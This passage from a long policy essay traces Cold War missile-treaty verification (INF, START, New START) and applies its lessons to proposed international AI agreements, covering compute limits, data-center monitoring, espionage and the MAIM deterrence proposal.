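| American, range 500 to 1,000 km | 0 | 170 |

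About half of the Soviet missiles in the table were not deployed. They were in places such as depots, repair shops and training centres.

Banning these missiles completely made some of the monitoring easier. Until July 1987 the two sides planned to let each country keep missiles with a total of 100 warheads outside Europe, which for the Soviet Union meant 33 SS-20s. Under that plan, both countries could have kept building and test-firing such missiles, and an analyst who saw an SS-20 would have had to work out whether it was one of the permitted 33. Under a total ban, a photograph of a single SS-20 after the deadline would prove a violation. American negotiators made this argument in Moscow in April 1987.

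But a total ban also made every hidden missile a violation, and made each one matter more. Under SALT's ceilings of more than 2,000 launchers and bombers, 50 extra missiles would have changed little, but after a total ban, 50 hidden SS-20s would be the only weapons of their kind in either country. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, wrote in 1987 that verification already "requires more than national technical means", as quoted in an article in the CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), a briefing file for a Senate hearing.

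### Moscow accepts inspectors and Washington has second thoughts

The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors for four decades, but its position changed under Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985 and thought the arms race was dangerous and ruinous for the Soviet economy. Savranskaya and Blanton trace the change through Soviet documents and memoirs in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons, using a plan the General Staff had drafted. At a summit in Reykjavik that October, he and Reagan agreed in principle that a detailed exchange of data would be central to verifying a missile treaty.

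Gorbachev still would not agree to a treaty on the missiles without limits on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences, partly in space. By early 1987 he feared the programme less, partly because Soviet scientists doubted it would work. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev also argued that the Soviet Union had to sign a separate treaty on the missiles soon if it wanted a larger one before Reagan left office. Gorbachev dropped the condition on 28 February.

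Gorbachev was also willing to overrule his armed forces. In April he agreed to include the SS-23, although the Soviet Union had tested the new missile to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov called this a "state crime". A few weeks later a West German amateur pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the incident to replace Sokolov.

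Once the Soviet Union was willing to admit inspectors, the American government had to consider admitting Soviet inspectors to the United States. In March 1987 the United States had proposed short-notice inspections of "suspect sites", places that might hold undeclared missiles. After Gorbachev accepted a total ban in July, the United States reconsidered this proposal. Any right of inspection would apply to both countries, so Soviet officials could have demanded entry to secret American facilities and to private property. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reports that the United States weighed this exposure against the benefits and settled for less than "anywhere, anytime" inspections.

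Senator Alan Cranston made the same point during the Senate's hearings on the treaty. He said the inspections favoured by Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, would give the Soviets "a free run" inside nuclear power plants in Helms's own state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms*. Some European allies were also cautious and would admit Soviet inspectors to American facilities on their soil but to no other part of their own bases.

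Accounts differ on which government wanted more intrusive inspections. Savranskaya and Blanton write that in late March 1987 the Soviet Union proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", which went well beyond what the United States would accept. According to the American staff history, the Soviet draft treaty of 27 April left out suspect-site inspections, although it went further than the American draft on some other points, such as visits to privately owned factories. Soviet public statements may have gone further than the negotiating text. The American agency also wrote its history for senators who were about to vote on the treaty, which gave it a reason to present the United States as the tougher negotiator. But in both accounts, the United States backed away from unlimited access once it became a real possibility.

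The superpowers faced the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. They chose inspections of declared sites, which exposed relatively little beyond the banned missiles, and gave up the right to search anywhere else. Finding an SS-20 at an undeclared site would still depend on satellites, spies and defectors.

### Declarations and the first inspections

Verification began with each government declaring the number and location of its missiles and launchers and supplying their dimensions, photographs, and site diagrams. The Soviet Union delivered its figures in four instalments, the last of them six days before the signing. Richter counts 133 Soviet sites and 34 American ones. Afterwards each side had to update the lists every six months, give 30 days' notice before it began to destroy missiles, and report any missile moved between sites within 48 hours of its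 arrival. The lists and reports made satellite pictures more useful, because analysts could raise a specific discrepancy if a satellite photographed a missile where the lists showed none and no report explained it.

The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, and a month later inspectors began checking the declarations. According to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, American teams had 60 days to carry out 133 of these "baseline" inspections. Soviet teams carried out 31 at 21 American sites. In the same period the two sides recorded 7,681 items covered by the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They also confirmed the standard length, diameter, height and weight of each type of missile so that later teams could recognise it.

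### Destroying the missiles

Both countries brought their missiles to a small number of elimination sites. Crews removed the warheads and guidance equipment, then burned, exploded or crushed what remained. They cut cruise missiles, which fly like small unmanned aircraft, into pieces. The treaty did not require either country to destroy the warheads. American negotiators preferred to concentrate on missiles partly because they expected the destruction of warheads to be very hard to verify.

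The Soviet Union also wanted to destroy some missiles by launching them. The United States objected at first, because data from such flights could help a country that cheated keep its hidden missiles reliable. The two sides eventually allowed up to 100 launches in the first six months. The missiles could transmit no telemetry except unencrypted signals for safety.

American inspectors watched every Soviet elimination. Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, describes leading a team that had complete access to the Kapustin Yar test site during its preliminary inspection. Satellites also checked part of the work. After a country demolished the structures at a missile base, it had to leave the remains visible from above for six months or until inspectors had visited.

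By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846, more than twice as many as the United States, which had destroyed 846.

### Visits at short notice

A government that had declared its missiles honestly in 1988 might still bring new ones to an old base later. To guard against this, the treaty let each side make short-notice inspections of operating or former bases and support sites on the lists. Each side could make 20 inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185 over 13 years.

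The inspecting country gave 16 hours' notice that a team would arrive at an agreed airport, but did not have to say which site the team would inspect. The team named the site between 4 and 24 hours after landing. The host country then had one hour to stop all banned missiles and launchers from leaving that site, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Soviet negotiators had wanted more time between the announcement and the visit, while the Americans insisted that inspections would be worth little without surprise.

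The negotiators also disagreed about what inspectors should do on arrival. The Soviet Union first proposed that they only count the missiles their hosts showed them. Under the final rules, they could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile or launcher. They could also measure the containers of permitted missiles from outside and scan them with radiation detectors. If they wanted a photograph, they had to ask their escorts to take it. These rules let inspectors search for large objects without letting them study the base freely.

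The inspectors recorded what they had counted and measured and could note anything ambiguous, but their governments decided whether the findings amounted to a violation. In this respect the INF Treaty worked like SALT, with inspectors as an additional source of information.

### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Early in 1987, the United States proposed keeping inspectors permanently at missile factories, but this no longer seemed necessary after the two sides agreed to ban production altogether. In October, however, the Soviet government disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile the Soviets could still build. A factory might therefore go on making SS-20s and pass them off to inspectors as SS-25s.

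Soviet negotiators said that satellites could tell a complete SS-20 from a complete SS-25, and that building hidden SS-20s in place of the larger SS-25s would make little sense. But the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Warheads Data Incomplete, U.S. Feels* (1987) reported that American officials expected conservative senators to want more assurance. The Soviet Union then revived the American idea by offering permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, where workers had assembled the SS-20 and now assembled the SS-25. In return, the United States gave Soviet inspectors access to a rocket plant at Magna, Utah, which had made stages for the American Pershing II missile.

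Each country could station up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant. The agreement allowed them to use imaging equipment to see inside every missile canister that left, and to have eight canisters a year opened to measure the stages. According to the Federation of American Scientists, arguments over procedures at the two gates took up much of the first 18 months of the Special Verification Commission, which the treaty set up for such disputes.

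Gate monitoring covered one factory in each country. Inspectors could confirm that no SS-20s were leaving Votkinsk, but they could not detect a secret assembly line elsewhere. Such a line would have needed suppliers, trained workers and storage, which would have given national technical means and human sources more chances to find it.

According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, American inspectors made 452 inspections from July 1988 on, including the visits to bases and elimination sites. American escorts accompanied 270 foreign teams over the same period.

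### How many SS-20s there were

The Soviet declaration allowed an unusual test of American estimates of how many SS-20s existed. The Soviet Union put the number at 650. The Los Angeles Times reported that a draft estimate by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, was about 1,000, while the CIA's estimates were closer to the Soviet figure. The final Soviet total was 654, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If that total was right, the Defense Intelligence Agency's draft estimate was more than 50 percent too high.

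Estimates for the whole Soviet force were too low. American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to give up missiles with at least 2,000 warheads, but the first Soviet figure was more than 2,900. Officials guessed that the difference came from spare missiles and from old SS-4s that had been retired and stored. The estimates for deployed missiles were better. The United States had publicly estimated that the Soviet Union had 441 SS-20s and about 110 SS-4s deployed, or about 551 in all, and the declared total was 470. Part of that difference probably arose because the Soviet Union was dismantling SS-4s at the time.

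In 1975, by comparison, American intelligence was off by only about 2 percent when it predicted the number of Soviet submarine launchers. The larger errors over the INF missiles support the House committee's warning about storage, because American agencies could disagree by hundreds of missiles when those missiles were kept indoors.

The comparison is useful only if the Soviet declaration was honest, and Helms suspected it was not. He asked Reagan to halt consideration of the treaty until the intelligence agencies settled the dispute. If the Defense Intelligence Agency was right, the Soviet Union was hiding about 350 SS-20s, and inspectors could not disprove this by counting the 654 it had declared. But a government trying to hide missiles had little reason to declare about 900 more warheads than its opponent expected.

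The ban on flight tests also reduced the danger from any hidden missiles. Edward Rowny, a Reagan adviser on arms control, told senators that without them the Soviet Union could not stay confident in an illegal stock for more than a few years. Flight tests were among the activities that national means detected best.

### Garages with opening roofs

Article XII of the treaty kept national means as a method of verification and carried over SALT's bans on interference and deliberate concealment. It also added a new requirement for the Soviet Union to display missiles to American satellites, because the SS-25s were kept in garages with sliding roofs and an SS-20 might have been hidden among them. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union at short notice to open the roofs at a base and bring the missiles out on their launchers to be photographed.

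The United States had sought to send inspectors to facilities connected with the SS-25. The open roofs gave it less information than inspectors would have gathered, but they let it look for SS-20s with its own satellites. This required Soviet cooperation but did not require letting foreigners into the base.

The treaty's later history shows how much depended on the inspections, which ended in 2001 after the agreed 13 years. After that, according to RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, the treaty provided for no regular or challenge inspections. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States published the missile's Russian name, 9M729,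 only in late 2017 and gave further details a year later. The delay is consistent with the disclosure dilemma, though it may have had other causes. American intelligence had convinced the US government that Russia had violated the treaty, but it could not settle the matter with Russia, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

### START, New START and the end of limits

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, or START, applied the INF Treaty's verification approach to long-range weapons. It took effect in 1994 and limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Unlike the INF Treaty, it left large forces in place, so inspectors had to count weapons at working bases rather than confirm that none remained. The inspection rules alone ran to 74 pages, and Mayhew and colleagues call the verification system by far the most detailed up to that time. It combined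 national means with inspections, continuous monitoring at missile plants, and exhibitions, at which one side displayed a weapon so the other could learn to identify it.

New START, signed in 2010, kept national means, data exchanges and inspections, which it limited to 18 a year, but ended the permanent monitoring at factory gates. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the objects on its front end, which the hosts were allowed to cover. Satellites could never make that count. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

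New START expired in February 2026. In April 2026, Mayhew and colleagues reported that nothing had replaced it and that some nuclear-armed states were raising their stated ceilings. The United States and Russia can still photograph each other's bases by satellite without a treaty. But they have no agreed number to compare the photographs with, and New START no longer obliges them to report changes or admit inspectors.

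### Cooperative Technical Means

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, written before New START expired, proposes a way to restore some limits without sending inspectors. It assumes that, in the near term, Russia will not accept intrusive inspections and a full replacement treaty is unlikely. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits and resume exchanging data. They would also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, and would expose weapons to them. The organisation calls this "Cooperative Technical Means". The INF Treaty's opening roofs were an early version of it.

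A country might, for example, open its silo doors when a satellite was due so that the other side could see which silos held missiles. It could paint a unique code on each mobile launcher and bomber to keep analysts from counting the same one twice. Much of the monitoring would rely on cameras and on radar satellites, which can make images at night and through cloud. The organisation argues that so many government and commercial satellites now watch missile fields, ports and airfields that a country could hardly build large numbers of silos in secret.

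Warheads are harder to count. One option is a rule like New START's, which counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Alternatively, a country could uncover the front end of a missile while a satellite passed overhead. Analysts could then count the re-entry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads on their way down, but could not tell whether each held a nuclear warhead or was a decoy. The count would therefore give the maximum number of warheads on that missile at the time. The owner could also add warheads afterwards, unless further checks made this too risky.

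The organisation acknowledges that such an agreement would leave some uncertainty, but argues that it would be easier to negotiate than one with inspectors and would make deception more expensive. The two governments could adopt it as a treaty or as an informal political arrangement, which other nuclear powers such as China might join.

For stored weapons, the proposal relies on radar images that could reveal unreported traffic around depots and so might catch a country moving missiles or warheads in or out. The images would not show how many weapons were already inside, which is the kind of count on which American estimates of the SS-20 force differed most.

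## The argument from 2023 to 2026 that national means are not enough for AI

A satellite can photograph a data center's building, cooling equipment and power lines, but not the work going on inside, just as it can photograph a missile depot but not its contents. Between 2023 and 2026 several researchers argued that many agreements on AI would therefore need more than the outside observation on which SALT relied.

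Baker ended his 2023 review of the nuclear record with lessons for AI. He considered rules on training large models, such as one that would stop a model's training once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level, and another that would require developers of models for autonomous weapons to train them in ways that reduce unintended behaviour. Because both rules concern what happens during the computation, Baker looked to mechanisms built into the chips, and to inspectors who would check that the mechanisms were present and intact. He thought that with enough preparation this would be no harder than what the nuclear powers had managed, though he expected governments to accept less cost and intrusion for AI as long as they gave it a lower priority than nuclear weapons.

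Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, listed ten ways to detect an unauthorised data center or an unauthorised training run. Five of them need little or no help from the suspected state. Wasil and his co-authors call all five national technical means, although whistleblowers and customs records fall outside the Cold War meaning of the term. For each method they also suggested ways to evade it:

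| Method | What it might reveal | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling units and waste heat | Build underground, or release the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | Power use that suggests a large cluster of chips | Mask the power use, or put the data center inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Unusual imports of chips and other parts | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
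| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and projects | Keep the organisation small and secretive |

Wasil and colleagues concluded that these methods could plausibly detect large facilities but would be weak against determined concealment and violations that exist only in software. They did not test the evasion techniques. A state would probably have to use several of these techniques at once, and each would add to the cost and to the number of people who knew about the evasion.

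### The argument in full

Harack and colleagues gave the argument its fullest form in 2025. They asked how one state could check that another was following rules on the development and use of AI, and concluded that unilateral verification alone could not do this reliably. Their reasoning rests on four premises:

1. AI chips are general-purpose, so the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work.
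2. Computation can move. Any suitable chips can run it, and a developer may be able to divide a large training run among many sites.
3. Observation from outside shows roughly how large a data center is, and perhaps what hardware it holds, but not which computations it performs.
4. Intelligence from inside a rival's AI programme is unreliable, is not equally available to both sides, and is often unusable in public.

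If all four are true, a government cannot be confident from its own sources that another state's computations follow the rules. National means would then mainly help catch false or incomplete declarations.

The conclusion does not apply to every agreement on AI. If several states pool money and chips in a joint project, for example, the members can normally see how it uses them. Harack and colleagues consider such agreements verifiable today. Their doubts are mainly about regulating AI and detecting emergencies in computer activity.

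They also deliberately make several pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train a model across distant sites with little loss of efficiency. Such assumptions are a cautious basis for arguing that inspections and monitoring devices could work, because a scheme that works in bad conditions should also work in better ones. But they also make national means more likely to fail, so using them to argue that national means would fail is not cautious.

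### What the size of a data center reveals

The premise that AI chips are general-purpose is hard to dispute. A cluster of them is far more versatile than the fermenters in Soviet biological institutes. Harack and colleagues add that even with substantial data on how the hardware is running, it would be very hard to classify the work reliably, whether or not the owner was hiding anything. A satellite picture gives an analyst much less information than that.

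The size of a site limits how much it can compute. A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40 percent of full speed, performs about 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or roughly 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If an agreement forbade training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the site could complete a forbidden run in 29 days and spend the rest of the year answering customers' questions. An observer who knew its exact capacity could conclude only that it had carried out between zero and twelve forbidden runs that year. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform only about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so the observer could rule out a forbidden run there unless other sites had contributed.

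SALT II got around a similar problem by assuming the worst about what a silo held. Negotiators could likewise treat every site capable of a forbidden training run as if it had carried one out, which would limit the size of data centers rather than their use. Countries would lose much more under this rule than they did under the one for missiles, because an overcounted data center might be serving millions of ordinary users, while a silo had no use besides holding missiles.

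Even a complete record of a computation might not show whether the resulting model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. No instrument can show that a model will cause harm before it does. Researchers are trying to read the internal workings of models, but their results are not yet conclusive enough for all experts to accept. Inspectors would have this problem too, so it does not show that inspections are better than national means, but it gives negotiators a reason to prefer a limit that depends on counting, such as a compute threshold, to a rule about what a model can do.

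### Moving and dividing the work

Unlike missile silos, chips can be moved. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was developing a model on chips that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Unnamed sources said that the chips were first installed in data centers in other countries, that server equipment makers inspected them there, and that smugglers then dismantled the installations and shipped the chips to China. According to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*, Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched but said it followed up every tip. If the report was correct, the inspections established only where the chips were at the time.

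Small sites would matter more if developers could divide a training run among them, because the size of each site would then no longer limit the size of the run. Eight sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster, and each would draw only about a megawatt. If dividing the run halved their efficiency, the developer would need sixteen.

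However, distributed training might be far less efficient than that. A state that wanted a very large model would then have to build a very large data center, which would itself signal the state's intent. Harack and colleagues concede this in a note, reasoning that a state would pay the extra cost of an enormous site only for a pressing reason, most likely to build an immense model. They set the point aside because they assume, without trying to measure it, that distributed training works.

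The objection is sound, but a giant site is a weaker signal than it would once have been. Newer models can use much more computation to answer questions, so a company may have a commercial reason to build an enormous data center. The signal would be clearest under an agreement that limited the size of all sites, regardless of their purpose.

The concentrated supply of advanced chips also makes hidden sites harder to build. Harack and colleagues point out that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture. Outsiders can therefore estimate how many such chips exist, and the more of them a state accounts for, the fewer it can have in secret. A state could evade this estimate by making chips in secret, but it would have to find the money and engineers to do so.

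### Intelligence from inside

Spies and hackers could in principle learn what satellites cannot detect. Harack and colleagues do not expect such access to be dependable, because a method that works one year may fail the next as security practices change. They think even the best intelligence services are unlikely to have continuous access to every computation in a rival's data centers.

A government would need something close to that to confirm that no forbidden run had taken place, but it might need only a single source on a single project to discover one. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection revealed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, although it came 17 years after the treaty was signed. Intelligence of this kind can deter cheating because a violator never knows who will talk, but it offers much less reassurance that nobody is cheating when no source has come forward.

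An agreement also requires confidence on both sides. In SALT, each superpower could count the other's silos with its own satellites. Access to AI programmes is less equal, according to Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He thinks China can observe American programmes more easily than the United States can observe Chinese ones, because security at American AI companies is lax and an open society restricts counterintelligence more. Leading Chinese companies are close to a government that can watch its own citizens more freely. But many of these companies publish their models, which anyone can then examine.

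Even reliable intelligence may be hard to use, because disclosing it can reveal how it was collected. This disclosure dilemma had already made it risky for American officials to complain about encrypted Soviet telemetry. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation, with new data on when governments disclosed intelligence, and found that governments often wanted to reveal what they knew about violations but held back to protect their sources and methods.

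The United States faced this choice over DeepSeek in February 2026. A senior American official said that the company had trained its newest model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, in breach of the American ban, and that the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official would not say how the government knew, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces that might show which chips it had used. The American government could act on this intelligence, but other governments had no way to check it. Although the dispute was about export controls, a treaty violation would raise the same difficulty.

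Secret intelligence remains useful despite the disclosure dilemma. A government can respond to a violation, or leave an agreement, without proving its case in public. It can also complain privately, as the United States did in the Standing Consultative Commission, or share intelligence with an international organisation. Carnegie and Carson found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers such sharing risky for both the intelligence agencies and the organisation that receives the secrets, but critical to effective verification. The IAEA can send inspectors to the site identified in a tip, which no one could do under an agreement verified by national means alone. The best-supported remedy for the dilemma is therefore a form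 of cooperative verification.

Governments may also stay silent about violations even when they have no source to protect. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a set of rules, because it shows other states how common cheating is and makes it seem more dangerous. A government with good evidence of a secret training run might therefore say nothing because it thought an announcement would encourage others to start their own.

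### What AI changes about espionage

AI systems in 2026 are far better at breaking into computer networks than they were when Harack and colleagues wrote, which could undermine their premise about intelligence. A state that could hack into its rival's data centers at will could read the records of a training run instead of guessing from the size of the building.

But defenders can use the same systems to find and repair weaknesses before an intruder does. They can also disconnect a secret project from outside networks, which is inconvenient but leaves a remote intruder few ways in. The advantage may shift between intruders and defenders, so a treaty meant to last for years cannot depend on intruders staying ahead.

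A treaty could not easily protect this kind of access either. In SALT the superpowers promised not to interfere with satellites that stayed in orbit, but it is hard to imagine a government promising to leave its laboratories open to hackers. Arnold's AI Frontiers essay points out that spying to follow a rival's progress differs little from stealing its secrets to catch up. An intruder who can read the training records may be able to copy the code or the finished model, so even a compliant state would have good reason to keep intruders out.

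In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) describes a similar contest over human spies. With cheap cameras, small drones and software that searches the recordings, a security service could follow every suspected foreign intelligence officer and identify each person the officer passes in the street. AI also makes it easier for a source to invent secrets and support them with convincing photographs and documents, but it may help agencies test their sources too. One system distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, though Mulligan expects it to do worse in the field. He adds that many people who work on AI have mixed feelings about it, which might make some of them willing to talk.

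Mulligan, a former CIA officer, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will fill other channels with false information. An essay from the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, describes the same problem for satellites and other sensors. AI could help analysts find hidden forces, but it could also help the other side hide them, for example by inserting fake images into a satellite feed. A state may therefore trust its information less even if it collects more of it.

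These changes make a secret AI project riskier to run, because its owner can never be sure that nobody has gained access. But they do not give each side reliable evidence that the other has no such project.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

The argument does not depend on distributed training when a rule limits what chips may compute, such as a ban on training models for a particular purpose. The chips are general-purpose and outsiders cannot see the workload, so national means fail unless intelligence from inside reveals it. The claim that such intelligence cannot do so reliably is the least certain part of the argument, since it depends on how well spies and hackers can get past current defences. But critics would have to show that both sides could get this intelligence year after year, which is much harder than showing that one side sometimes can.

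The argument is weaker for a limit on the size of data centers. If the agreement forbids large data centers, outsiders do not need to know what one is computing. Whether national means are enough then depends mainly on whether developers can do the forbidden work at sites too small for outsiders to find. The answer depends on detection and efficiency, and Harack and colleagues only assume it.

Neither argument depends on the disclosure dilemma. The dilemma makes a violation harder to prove to others, but it arises only after the verifying state has detected the violation.

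### How much cheating a government could tolerate

A few dozen hidden missiles would have mattered little under SALT, but a single hidden training run might matter far more if it produced a model that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Harack and colleagues expect states to demand a high degree of certainty for this reason. If states cannot get it, they may reject an agreement that would leave all of them better off.

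In Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model, with the same numbers as before, an agreement without inspections can hold only if

*τ* ≥ (*G* − 2) / 9

where *τ* is the chance of detecting an attempt to cheat and *G* is the cheat's gain from success. If *G* is 11, detection has to be certain. Above 11, the agreement fails however good the monitoring is, because an attempt might succeed anyway and the gain would be worth the risk. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that better satellites cannot rescue every agreement.

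A large cluster could also finish a forbidden training run in about a month, far less time than it took to build a silo. The violation would then be hard to reverse. The superpowers could demolish a silo in view of each other's satellites, but a model is a set of computer files, and Harack and colleagues note that it is extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a piece of data.

A hidden training run 10 percent above a threshold would probably matter as little as a 165-kiloton nuclear test when the limit was 150 kilotons. The dangerous violation would be training a model far more capable than any the agreement allowed. That would normally take much more computation, which would be easier to notice, though better algorithms could reduce the amount.

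It is also uncertain how quickly a more capable model would change the balance of power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, cited in the Modern War Institute essay, has argued that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy. According to the same essay, however, a very advanced AI might quickly yield a weapon able to disable an enemy's defences. Governments could tolerate some undetected cheating if Ding's pattern holds, much as they did under SALT, but almost none if such a weapon is possible.

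### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Another proposal would rely on intelligence and threats before any agreement exists. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. They expect that if a state's rival seemed close to building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, the state would sabotage the project because waiting might mean permanent domination. The sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and wider hostilities. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

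MAIM requires each state to know how far its rivals have got, and at first it would learn this largely through espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think this is realistic because intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology, and the leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers. They cite projections that a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

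Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not require a precise definition of the forbidden activity. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified the threshold, and no rival seems eager to test it. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could begin with espionage and develop into international verification, because the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections.

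*Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping the development of the most advanced AI, argues that this last step is circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage if its rival crosses a line, but without inspections it cannot tell whether the rival has crossed it. The essay also argues that the line would probably be unclear. AI does a growing share of research at AI companies, and each small increase looks much like the one before. A developer can also improve a model considerably after training, in ways that even its own staff did not foresee.

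Arnold worries mainly that governments could misjudge their rivals. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might watch chips and data centers closely and miss a better algorithm. He gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had cost much less to build than comparable American models.

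False alarms could be common. Suppose a rival has 20 large data centers and one of them houses a forbidden project. An intelligence service recognises a real project 90 percent of the time and wrongly suspects an ordinary site 10 percent of the time. On average it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. A mistaken suspicion led to a question and an explanation in the Standing Consultative Commission, but it could lead to an attack under MAIM.

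Even after air samples revealed the first Soviet nuclear test, some senior American officials were not convinced until they saw further intelligence, according to the Modern War Institute essay. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent of those samples for superintelligence, and suggests that governments may recognise it only gradually.

Sabotage might not work well enough either. According to MIRI's essay, Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to destroy Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run was damaged could restart from a saved copy. In another RAND analysis, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter a rival even if sabotage works. As quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, their argument is that a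 state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well take the risk of continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the rival by forcing it to spend heavily on protection.

According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that protection may make AI projects so resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage that only missile strikes could stop them. States would then have to choose between accepting a rival's project and starting a war. Stronger network defences would probably also keep out many of the spies the scheme depends on.

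Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the complaint about poor intelligence applies to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that their proposal creates the danger, but it does not show that governments can learn what they need to know through espionage. Their plan to add inspections suggests that they do not expect to rely on espionage for long. MAIM is therefore only a limited objection to Harack and colleagues, because it gives reasons to think that states would act on incomplete intelligence, but not that such intelligence could verify compliance with an agreement.

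MIRI's alternative is to set limits at an earlier stage, on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would delay or forfeit some benefits of advanced AI. SALT's negotiators made a similar choice when they limited launchers.

Other writers propose reducing what a state would lose if it failed to detect a violation. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first, so that the United States could withstand a rival's breakthrough without having to prevent it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, resilience lowers *G*, the gain from a secret project. If better defences cut *G* from 10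 to 5 in the example above, the required chance of detection would fall from nearly nine in ten to one in three.

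## What can be seen of AI data centers from outside

To verify a limit on the size of data centers by national means, governments would need to find the sites above the limit and estimate their size. Researchers have measured how well outsiders can do parts of this, mostly with commercial satellite images and public records.

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI hardware, argued that satellite pictures are of limited use for tracking computing power because an analyst cannot easily tell from them how many chips a building contains, what type they are or how much power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) recounts this argument and accepts that no camera in orbit can photograph the chips. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, claims more narrowly that pictures can verify construction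 and give a broad estimate of capacity, based on evidence from two sites.

### Ajman and Colossus

In October 2024 Khazna, the largest builder of data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. A free satellite picture from the day before, with a resolution of ten metres, shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. On 21 April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but a sharper picture from 3 April shows bare ground where the eastern part of the main building was to stand. Pictures from late May and June still show foundation work, and the visible steel was only nearing completion in August.

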